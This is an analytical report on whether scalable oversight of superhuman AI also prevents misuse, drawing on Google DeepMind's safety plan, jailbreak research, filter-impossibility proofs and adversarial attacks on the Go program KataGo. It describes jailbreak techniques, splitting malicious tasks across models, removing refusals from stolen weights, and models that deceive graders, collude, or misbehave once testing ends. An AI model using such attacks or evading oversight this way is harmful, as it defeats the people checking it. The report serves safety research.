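# Adversarial users and misaligned models: does solving oversight also solve misuse?

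## The hostile user, the misaligned model, and the claim that one solution covers both

Developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, build in safeguards against serious harm. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately gets a model to help cause such harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the model itself knowingly causes such harm against the developer's intent, with "knowingly" used in a broader sense than usual. Developers mostly use different tools for the two problems. They counter misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by banning abusive customers. For misalignment, they look for better ways to check a model's work and to train on the results.

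Once a model outperforms the people who check it, a harmful output may look harmless to every human reader, which is an obstacle for both efforts. One could conclude that preventing misuse of superhuman AI is only a special case of the wider problem of judging work that humans cannot fully follow. If so, separate research on hostile users is a stopgap. Otherwise, a developer could solve the judging problem completely and still have a model that criminals can misuse.

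Suppose a model drafts a commercial contract several thousand pages long. Each clause looks ordinary on its own, but a definition near the beginning, a payment schedule about eight hundred pages later, and a termination right in an annex together mean that one party will lose most of its money. That party's lawyers review the draft, notice nothing, and advise it to sign.

In version A, the user wanted to commit fraud. They asked for the features that would make it work, gave an innocent business reason for each, and hid the real purpose from the model. In version B, the user honestly asked for a fair agreement and the model deliberately added those features, though the resulting contract could be identical to the one in version A.

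Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that even expert lawyers would take a very long time to verify that a contract of this length does what the client wanted. Their example involves no fraud.

### Which actor has bad intent

The April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm to humanity from AI systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by structure, above all by which actor has bad intent, rather than by subject such as hacking or biology, because the measures that work against a bad human differ a great deal from those that work against a bad AI. There are four areas of risk. In misuse, "The user is an adversary", and in misalignment, "The AI is an adversary". Mistakes are harms that an AI system causes without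 realising it, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper does not address these last two areas.

Version A of the contract is a case of misuse in which the model did what the user asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that misuse can occur even when the system does what the user wants, so obedience alone doesn't prevent it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

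The meaning of "knowingly" matters for version B. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must exist somewhere in the system or in the training that produced it. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it. An *extrinsic* reason is a factor in the surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, if a model tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, they count this as a mistake rather than misalignment.

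So the model in version B need not have schemed. Its training may have rewarded contracts that earned one side more money, and it may have learned to tilt the terms that way. It may even "believe" that the terms are fair. Shah and colleagues describe a stock-trading system that gains reward for making money and loses reward only when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training might then select for a system that honestly regards its trades as legitimate. All of these cases count as misalignment. The contract would instead be a mistake if its clauses did harm only because nobody had told the model some fact about the other party.

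Milder cases occur in existing systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models. The writer had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but found their outputs on very hard tasks quite commonly "extremely misleading". Models also made up excuses for stopping early, and the writer could not easily tell whether the models believed these excuses. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a definition that required proof of intent to deceive would be hard to apply.

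The two versions of the contract differ in what an assessor has to examine. Whatever caused the trap in version B is in the model or its training, so in principle examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input. To assess misuse, as Shah and colleagues point out, an assessor has to look at the wider setting in which people use the model. The user's purpose in version A, for example, exists only in the user's head.

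They also warn that the areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Version A can also fall into the overlap. If the model could have predicted that the clauses would defraud someone, and wrote them against its developer's wishes, it also knowingly caused harm on a literal reading of the definition. Richard Ngo, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, objects to the distinction more broadly, arguing that much of the technical work is the same for both threats.

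### Graders, refusals and jailbreaks

A grader is any person, model or procedure that judges whether an output is acceptable. A grader's scores determine which behaviour training strengthens, and after release a grader can check replies before they reach the user. The lawyers who reviewed the contract were graders, and they failed in the same way in both versions. A harmlessness grader judges only whether a given reply to a given request would help cause harm.

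Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of training data. Demonstrations give a harmful request and a suitable refusal for the model to imitate. Comparisons give two replies to the same request, with the harmless one labeled as better. Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. The result can be no better than the labels that separate harmful requests from ordinary ones.

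A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model give help that its refusal training taught it to withhold. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction that overrides earlier ones. The intent is still harmful, but the new wording stops the model from refusing. The user in version A instead chose innocent reasons to get help from a model that would have refused an open request for fraud. A universal jailbreak is one attack pattern that works across most harmful requests in a domain. It worries developers more than a jailbreak that works for only one request, because whoever finds it can keep getting harmful answers.

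A jailbroken model lacks adversarial robustness, the ability to behave correctly even on inputs chosen by someone searching for a failure. The basic method for obtaining it is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which a model fails, train it to behave correctly on them, and then search again.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for correctly judging the outputs of a system more capable than its human judges. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instead defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and *Calibrating Conservatism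 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. The long contract is hard to check under either definition, but the claim that one solution covers both hostile users and misaligned models depends on the later one.

Google DeepMind calls this "amplified oversight", and Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. A human's feedback on an output should be as good as if the human understood every reason the AI had for producing it and could reflect without limit. The paper's main candidate is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. For the contract, a second AI would pick out the three clauses that interact and explain how, so the judge would assess a few paragraphs instead of several thousand pages.

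### How Google DeepMind divides the work

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues aim to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them. Jailbreak resistance is part of this effort, along with refusal training, user monitoring, access restrictions and protection of model weights against theft.

The misalignment argument starts from two ways a model can go wrong. Specification gaming means scoring well with a flawed grader by doing something the grader's designers did not want. If contracts containing traps earn high scores in training because the graders overlook the traps, training will teach the model to write them. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if every grade is correct. The model behaves well in training but pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike training. It might have learned to write contracts that a reviewer will approve. As long as reviewers catch every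 unfair term, nobody can distinguish this from having learned to write fair contracts. The difference shows when the model has to write a contract too long for anyone to check.

Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming by correcting the grades a model receives in training. For inputs unlike those in training, Shah and colleagues propose a separate method, robust training, which widens the range of training inputs and looks especially for dangerous ones on which the model fails. They separate the two partly because they expect amplified oversight to take too many resources to apply to every action, especially after release, even if it can determine whether any single action is acceptable. They think a limited amount will probably secure good behaviour in the average case, but it may not prevent rare failures, such as those of a model that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence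 that testing is over.

The plan uses adversarial training against misuse, as the basic defence against jailbreaks, and against misalignment, as a technique of robust training. It also uses red teams, groups that attack a system on the developer's behalf, for both problems. Red teams act as hostile users when testing for misuse, and instruct or retrain the model to attempt harm when testing for misalignment. The developer can use the results of either kind of test in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

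Besides distinguishing the two adversaries, the paper distinguishes judging an output correctly from getting a model to act on that judgment everywhere. This second distinction applies to misalignment as much as to misuse, and it matters more to the claim of a common solution than who has bad intent.

### The reduction

This report reconstructs that claim, which it calls the reduction, from premises that mostly appear separately, some in work on refusals and others in work on oversight. Shah and colleagues do not make the claim. The premises, in order, are as follows.

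1. Refusal training needs labels: someone or something has to determine, for each training example, whether the reply would help cause harm.
2. Humans cannot label harm that they cannot recognise, and with superhuman systems they will often fail to recognise it.
3. Scalable oversight supplies correct labels in exactly those cases.
4. Scalable oversight therefore supplies what the prevention of misuse needs, and preventing misuse of superhuman AI is a special case of it.

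The claim is appealing because a grader that could work out how the contract's clauses interact would find the fraud whether the user or the model intended it, so the same research would help in both cases.

Human labelling fails only where the request looks innocent, the harm is hidden in the reply, and refusing the whole topic would turn away too many honest users. A person can label a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful without being able to judge the answer. A developer that cannot tell fraudulent contracts from fair ones could have its model refuse all very long contracts and accept losing some honest customers. Version A meets all three conditions. It is unclear how much misuse of future systems will meet them, and the reduction covers at most that share.

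It is still an assumption that scalable oversight will deliver correct labels. Anthropic reported an encouraging early experiment in 2022 using MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a timed reading-comprehension test. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without help. But an assistant that makes errors is very different from a model that has deliberately hidden something harmful in its work. Four years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

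### Why correct labels may not be enough

Even if the labels are perfect, the conclusion does not follow, because correct labels do not ensure correct behaviour on inputs that an attacker chooses. Training shapes what a model does on the training examples and may shape what it does on similar inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that are different.

Known jailbreaks fit this picture. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts them by the weakness in safety training that they exploit. Some create a conflict between a model's training to refuse and its training to follow instructions, for example by demanding that the reply open with an enthusiastic yes. Others use kinds of input that appeared in pretraining, the early phase in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, but that safety training covered poorly. A standard example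 is a harmful request written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Anyone who decodes the request can immediately label it as harmful. The model fails to refuse because safety training included hardly any refusal examples in that form, and a more capable grader would not have changed that unless someone had also thought to include them.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* shows the gap especially clearly. Its training data pair 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests. The target behaviour comes from the model itself, which refuses the direct requests by default. The model could already produce the right response, and training had to extend it to other wordings.

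Image recognition has a longer record, and labels for photographs are easy to obtain and mostly uncontroversial. Yet Shah and colleagues, citing the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, note that after a decade of work and over 9,000 papers it is still easy to find adversarial examples, inputs that make a classifier go wrong. The comparison is imperfect, since this result assumes full access to the classifier's internals, which a chatbot's customers do not have. Text is also harder to search than images, which slows attackers down but makes it harder for anyone to establish that a language model has become robust. Shah and colleagues think total robustness to jailbreaks might not be possible, and they recommend adding other defences.

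People who expect a good deal from scalable oversight have also treated robustness as a separate item. In a reply under *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team expected scalable oversight to contribute much to aligning roughly human-level research models, "by creating very precise training signals". The team member also named adversarial training and testing among the other core pieces. Discussing misuse in *Buck's Shortform*, Buck writes that training models to refuse catastrophic requests robustly might require improvements in adversarial robustness.

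A defender of the reduction could answer that the grader should read every reply before the user does, as well as labelling training data. A strange prompt would then have to get past both the model and the grader. It is harder to say whether even a perfect grader would suffice in that role, and the expense of checking every reply counts against the idea. The defender could also count adversarial robustness as part of scalable oversight. That would make the reduction nearly true by definition, but it would lose most of its value as guidance because somebody would still have to do the work on jailbreaks.

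### How the two adversaries differ

The gap between labels and behaviour affects misaligned models too, as goal misgeneralisation shows. But a hostile user and a misaligned model find a safeguard's failures in different ways, and the developer has different means of stopping each.

| | Hostile user | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches for the failure? | A person or group, often with the help of software | The training process, which strengthens whatever scores well; later perhaps the model itself |
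| What do they control? | The input: prompts, the course of a conversation, sometimes data for further training | The output, including any explanation that comes with it |
| When do they act? | Mostly after release | During training, testing and use |
| How many attempts do they get? | As many as money, accounts and monitoring allow; one success may be enough | Very many graded outputs in training; in use, each repetition risks discovery |
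| Can the developer identify and exclude them? | In part, through identity checks, vetting and bans | Not by a ban; the developer has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |

A misaligned model can learn to exploit a grader's blind spot without planning to, because training tries out many outputs and reinforces those the grader scores well. More capable models could also do so deliberately. Shah and colleagues note that a model may understand that a grader is judging it and therefore behave differently, even adversarially. They compare this to defending against human attackers, and remark that it is unusual for AI systems, whose designers often assume an environment that doesn't change.

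More attempts do not always help the attacker. Shah and colleagues consider a related case, in which a misaligned grader lets another model's bad behaviour pass, and observe that the grader has to stay silent reliably. If it flags the behaviour even half of the time, the developer can probably train the behaviour away or discover the misalignment. The same reasoning helps against a model that plants traps in many contracts, provided that the grader can see at least some of the traps, but it helps little when a single contract does all the damage. By contrast, a user who fails ninety-nine times and succeeds once still gets what they wanted, unless the developer noticed the failures and closed the account.

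Closing accounts works only against human users. Shah and colleagues cite banks as one precedent for screening them, since banks verify who their customers are, look harder at the risky ones and watch for unusual activity. An AI developer could likewise ask for identity documents, review a customer's past requests and reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users. The developer cannot exclude the model this way, because the model is the product. It can treat the model as an untrusted insider, with narrow permissions and thorough logging, or replace a suspicious action with one from a system it trusts more. Any fault the developer misses in the model will also spread further than one customer's scheme, because the model that planted the trap in version B is drafting contracts for other customers at the same time.

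## What a perfect harmlessness grader would and would not fix

When a real safeguard fails, it is often unclear whether the grader was wrong or whether it was right and the safeguard failed anyway. A thought experiment can separate these cases by giving the developer a perfect harmlessness grader, G. For a request x and a reply y, G(x, y) equals 1 if the reply would help cause harm and 0 otherwise. No oversight research could produce better labels than G does, so better labels cannot prevent whatever misuse remains possible with G in place.

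A lot depends on what "perfect" means here.

- A *training-perfect* grader labels every example in the training data correctly.
- A *reply-perfect* grader is correct on every possible pair of request and reply, including pairs that an attacker designs to fool it.
- An *outcome-perfect* grader is also correct about what happens afterwards, taking into account other conversations, other accounts and facts that nobody told the system.

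These names and most of the arithmetic below, which uses invented numbers, do not come from a published source, but several authors have made individual steps of the argument.

### Perfect labels used only in training

In the simplest version of the reduction, the developer labels training examples with G, trains a model M on them, and releases M without G. Developers mostly judge M by its average performance, but an attacker cares about the inputs on which it performs worst.

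Let r(x) be the probability that M gives a harmful reply to the request x, and D(x) the share of training requests that are x. Then:

average failure rate = the sum of D(x) · r(x) over all requests

worst-case failure rate = the largest r(x) of any request

Suppose M always replies harmfully to one request and never to any other, and that this request makes up one in a million training requests. M's average failure rate is then one in a million, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%, so anyone who knows the request gets harmful help on the first try.

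Perfect labels can remove this failure only if the request comes up in training, where G would mark the reply as harmful. If the developer draws a million training requests at random, a one-in-a-million request has about a 37% chance of never appearing. Attackers can construct requests that are far rarer.

A low average failure rate does limit failures on common requests. A request's failure rate can be at most the average divided by the request's frequency. If the average is one in a million, M can fail at most once in a thousand times on a request that makes up a thousandth of the data. For a request rarer than one in a million, the division gives a number above 1, so the average sets no limit. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* similarly concludes that training a model to behave acceptably gives a guarantee only for the average case, and only while the inputs in use follow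 the training distribution. A hostile user deliberately chooses inputs that don't follow it.

The failures need not sit in one request either. Suppose that every attempt of a certain kind succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, so M refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This comes to about 63% for 10,000 attempts and about 95% for 30,000. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If M answers a given prompt the same way every time, repeating the prompt doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

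*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general version in which each query has its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one bad output is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. The paper found that many queries have a probability above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks that seem to fail because the model usually refuses. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas released models process billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear in use.

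If each failed attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the attacker's account closed, and p is still 0.0001, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban falls to about 9%. With twenty accounts in succession, it rises back to about 85%. So the same model can be fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on how hard it is to open a new account, which doesn't depend on the quality of the labels.

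### The grader as a release gate

The developer could instead place G between the model and the user. M writes a reply, G checks it, and the user receives it only if G returns 0. If G is reply-perfect, no individually harmful reply reaches the user.

This guarantee requires no assumption about M, so the gate holds the reply back whether M has been jailbroken or is actively deceptive. The gate would also stop the fraudulent contract, as long as someone who fully understood the request and the contract could recognise the trap from those two texts alone.

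The reduction seems to hold for single replies, but the definition of a reply-perfect grader already includes adversarial robustness, because the grader must answer correctly even on pairs that an attacker designs. The thought experiment therefore moves the jailbreak problem from the model to the grader, where it is solved by assumption. The reduction's premises don't guarantee that robustness, since a grader could be very good at judging outputs too complicated for humans and still misjudge a short, simple reply in a strange format.

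Defenders of the reduction can point out that any scalable oversight method already needs some robustness, because the model it oversees may be misleading it. But a hostile user attacks through the request, perhaps by asking M to spell out the dangerous part in the first letters of each line or to add a paragraph addressed to the grader. A grader trained against deceptive models would plausibly resist some of these tricks, but it isn't guaranteed to resist all of them.

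A reply-perfect grader also probably cannot exist in general. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) imagine a "harmfulness oracle", an ideal judge of how much harm an answer does, which the developer's filter cannot consult. They prove that for every language model there is a second, about equally fast, and an oracle that counts the second model's outputs as harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it uses more computation than the models do.

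The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a long computation. The proof rules out a general guarantee that an efficient filter can catch every harmful output of every model. But it uses a model and a standard of harm built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary contracts or chemistry questions pose the same problem. Ball and colleagues give a more familiar example of an output that may be hard to judge: a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

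### When a cheap copy replaces the grader

Even if G exists, it may be too expensive to run all the time. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, the head of Redwood Research's adversarial training team, considered a nearly identical case, in which scalable oversight is solved but its perfect training signal is too expensive to produce constantly. He said the trained system then has to get things right by itself every time, or very nearly. He credited the researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the problem this way, into good oversight and the avoidance of rare catastrophes.

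The obvious way to save compute is to train a small, fast classifier, C, on G's judgments and use C as the gate. All of C's training labels are correct, but C, like M, is a learned model that is accurate on average over the examples it has seen, with no guarantee elsewhere. G is training-perfect again, this time as the source of the gate's training labels.

The second layer still helps. If a jailbreak works on M once in 10,000 attempts, C misses one harmful reply in a hundred, and the two failures are independent, then one attempt in a million succeeds. Ten thousand attempts would give the attacker about a 1% chance of success instead of 63%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an encoding that was rare in M's training data was probably rare in C's too, and an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both at once. Ziegler's team built a small version of such a gate, a classifier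 that screened story sentences for injuries. Adversarial training made the classifier somewhat more robust to the kinds of attack the training covered, but Ziegler thought other attacks probably remained.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that read only the request and use much less computing power than the model. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle and sends the puzzle as part of an otherwise innocent prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter, which has to run much faster than the model to be worth having, runs out of time before it can detect the instruction. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived. Still, the construction shows why a large difference in computing power between filter and model is itself a weakness, since it allows attackers to hide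 instructions from the filter.

A filter that reads the reply is more likely to catch this attack, because the model has already solved the puzzle and the harmful content may now be readable. The attacker will probably respond by asking the model to disguise its answer too. The developer could make the filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to align the filter.

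Shah and colleagues propose a compromise in Google DeepMind's plan. A system that uses few resources monitors all outputs and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that use more, such as those amplified oversight could provide. In the thought experiment, G judges only the replies that C flags. This works well if C at least has low confidence when it is wrong. It fails when C confidently rates a harmful reply as harmless, because that reply never reaches G.

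The developer could also have G check a random 1% of the replies that C lets through. If an attacker's project needs a hundred harmful replies, G then has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. The check comes too late to stop that reply, but it may stop the project. It does very little against someone who needs only one reply.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Some harms appear only when replies are combined. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested an attacker who can use both a capable frontier model that refuses malicious requests and a weaker, openly available model that mostly complies but often lacks the skill to do the job. The attacker gives the difficult, innocent part of the task to the frontier model and the easy, malicious part to the weak one.

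In one experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security hole, such as a file-upload script that lets an intruder reach other parts of the server. The attacker asked a version of Anthropic's Claude 3 for a secure program, without mentioning the hole, and then had the weak model add the hole. Across 300 such tasks, the combination of Claude 3 Opus and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 succeeded 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best.

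That was the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus's help. For tasks that were hard to split by hand, the weak model invented three related but innocent tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. This raised the best success rate on malicious hacking scripts from 11% to 22%.

The evidence is limited because another language model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and contained the hole, and a model had also written the tasks. The researchers also did not try hard to jailbreak the frontier models, so a direct attack might have done better on some tasks. These limits don't affect the logical point that the method works without any jailbreak. The frontier model wrote secure code for someone who asked for secure code, and G would correctly return 0 for that reply.

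A person skilled enough to split the task may hardly need the models, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt accept that combining models helps only an attacker who cannot produce the result alone. They say this happens when the attack has to run automatically and when the models are superhuman. The reduction is about the second case. They also cite a 2023 argument by Glukhov and colleagues that one model can be enough, because a user can ask a single censored model for a series of innocent pieces and put them together.

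A reply-perfect grader could block the secure program because somebody might tamper with it, but only by blocking it for everyone, including the thousands of honest programmers who make the same request. G has to return the same value whenever the request and the reply are the same, so it could treat the attacker differently only if it had information that is in neither text.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a broader argument on this lack of information in *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay highlighted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text is that of an ordinary work email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never receives it, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse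 ordinary emails too.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other areas. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can have a model summarise news stories accurately and add the misleading framing separately. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

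They allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. A blanket refusal is also sometimes justified even though it blocks some acceptable requests. For example, a model asked for nude images cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented, and a developer loses little by having it refuse all such requests.

The argument seems strongest where the harmful ingredient is separate from the reply and easy to add, and phishing is an almost ideal example. It is weaker where most of the danger is in the reply itself. A complete, working protocol for making a particular pathogen more transmissible is dangerous in itself, so a good grader could act on it without knowing who asked. More capable models can give more complete answers to such requests, which makes the grader more useful. They can also give better answers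 to the innocent-looking parts of a task that a user has split up, which makes the grader less useful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between biology and fraud.

An outcome-perfect grader would handle all of these cases, but besides good judgment it would need to know what the user intends, what they asked elsewhere, and what another company's model will do with the answer. A developer can get some of this information by reviewing accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this is much easier than judging one query at a time, because the reviewer may have hundreds of queries to go on and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent. No developer has the rest, and scalable oversight doesn't provide it, because it helps a judge understand a difficult output but gives no information about what is on someone else's computer.

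### Models that leave the developer's control

A gate works only on users who have to go through it. Someone who steals M's weights can run M without G. The refusals M learned in training are part of the weights, but the thief can train M further until it no longer refuses, however well G labelled the original training data. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt mention that users can already remove refusals this way from openly released models, whose refusal training is often weaker to begin with.

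Other measures do help, such as limiting the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Shah and colleagues propose this limit and, to make it practical, suggest that staff do their normal development work through interfaces the company can secure. They also observe that an attacker can switch to a less careful developer's system, which a perfect grader at one company would not prevent.

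Further training is less of a problem when it happens on the developer's servers. A customer may train their private version of M to stop refusing, but if its replies still pass through G, G blocks the harmful ones.

### If oversight includes finding the inputs

The best defence of the reduction starts with how G would help adversarial training. An automated red-teamer, a model that writes attacks, sends a request to M. G labels M's reply correctly and without human effort, and the developer trains M on every failure. In Ziegler's project, people had to write attacks and check whether the resulting text really described an injury, and the cost of their time shaped the whole design. With G, the developer can run the automated loop on both M and the classifier C as many times as the computing budget allows.

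If "oversight" covers this entire loop, including the search for inputs, then robustness is part of oversight and the reduction holds for refusals and jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues give some support for this wider definition. They describe part of their misalignment work as deciding where to get oversight, meaning on which tasks a model needs it to turn out aligned. On that reading, an attacker's strange prompt is another input where the developer failed to apply oversight.

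But G helps much less with the search than with the labelling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), there are roughly 10^470 different 100-token prompts, so no one can check them all. G can confirm that a proposed attack works, but it returns 0 for every failed attack, however close it came to working. That gives a red-teamer less to learn from than the continuous score that guided the people who attacked Ziegler's classifier.

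The developer can get more out of a yes-or-no grader by sending the same request many times and counting how often G grades the reply as harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues do something similar with simpler stand-ins for G, such as the probability that a particular keyword appears in instructions for a dangerous chemical. They extrapolate from the ten highest-risk queries in a small test to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also used the forecasts to divide computing power more efficiently between red-teaming models.

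Forecasting helps with the search, and a perfect grader would improve it. But the method assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to what they learned. The forecast therefore does not cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt, even under the wider definition of oversight.

### Unusual inputs without a hostile user

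The gap between correct labels and correct behaviour is no reason to treat misuse as a special problem, because the same gap occurs in goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as a form of robustness failure.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* gives an example from a video game. An agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is what its designers want. In training, collecting the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level. The agent learns to go to the end, and it keeps doing so later, when the coin is no longer there. Every reward was correct, so a training-perfect G would have changed nothing, just as it changes nothing for a request that never came up in training.

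Ziegler made the same point about deception, saying that even with a perfect training signal, a system can behave well throughout training and fail afterwards. For the same reason, goal misgeneralisation is a problem for safety cases that infer a model's good behaviour from its training incentives. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind find it unclear how a developer could show that training covered enough of the situations a system will meet in use.

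The two threats differ in who or what chooses the unusual input. A person misusing a model looks for one, whereas the agent in the coin game meets a level unlike the earlier ones because circumstances change. A deceptive model might itself choose when to act. Ziegler described one such model that waits for a clear sign that training is over, and another that cannot recognise such a sign and instead misbehaves at random, so rarely that it will probably get through training undetected. If it misbehaves once in a million outputs, 100,000 graded outputs have only about a 10% chance of including even one case, while a billion replies after release would include about a thousand.

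Red teams can imitate some of these choosers better than others. They can write jailbreaks much as a hostile user would, but they have more trouble faking convincing evidence that a model has been deployed, and some triggers are practically impossible to produce. Filan quotes an example from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) of a model that misbehaves only when a standard numerical fingerprint of its input begins with 80 zeros in binary. About one random input in 10^24 has that property. A reply-perfect gate would catch the bad output without anyone having to find the trigger first, which is a considerable advantage over training if the developer can afford to run the gate.

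Filan also suggested that a misaligned model might steer events towards a situation absent from its training and misbehave only there. Ziegler replied that such steering is already unacceptable behaviour, and that oversight should detect and stop it before the final failure. Overseers have no closely comparable chance to stop a hostile user early, because the user can develop an attack privately on an openly released model and send it to M only once it works.

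## Go programs and language models that fail although the right answer is known

No developer has a perfect grader for harmlessness, but some other tasks can be graded almost perfectly. The rules of a board game determine who won, and nobody disputes whether two passwords match. If systems trained on such tasks still fail under attack, grading errors cannot fully explain jailbreaks.

### Go, where the rules settle every result

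In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture groups of the opponent's stones. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win and suggests moves. Training adjusts the estimates toward the result of each finished game, which the rules determine exactly, and the suggestions toward the moves that KataGo's search favors after looking ahead.

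In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to defeat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the weights.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

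Repeating the attack on the patched version produced an adversary with a completely different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

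The adversary is bad at Go in general and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Like a universal jailbreak, the strategy is something a person can learn and reuse. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

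KataGo's training signal contained some errors, even though the rules scored each game correctly. The score depends on the moves that the two copies of KataGo actually played. If both copies misjudge a ring-shaped group, neither will attack it, and its owner may go on to win. That result trains the network to rate the position as good for the owner. A grader with access to the result of perfect play would have marked the position differently.

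Even that grader could have helped only if these positions came up in training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that a program that trains only against itself explores too little, and so learns to judge groups in a way that fails badly when they form a ring.

### Defences that stop only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This supplied positions that its training had lacked, and the rules of Go scored the games automatically. By May 2023, a KataGo network searching only 32 positions per move won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training compute by about half. It won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096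 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

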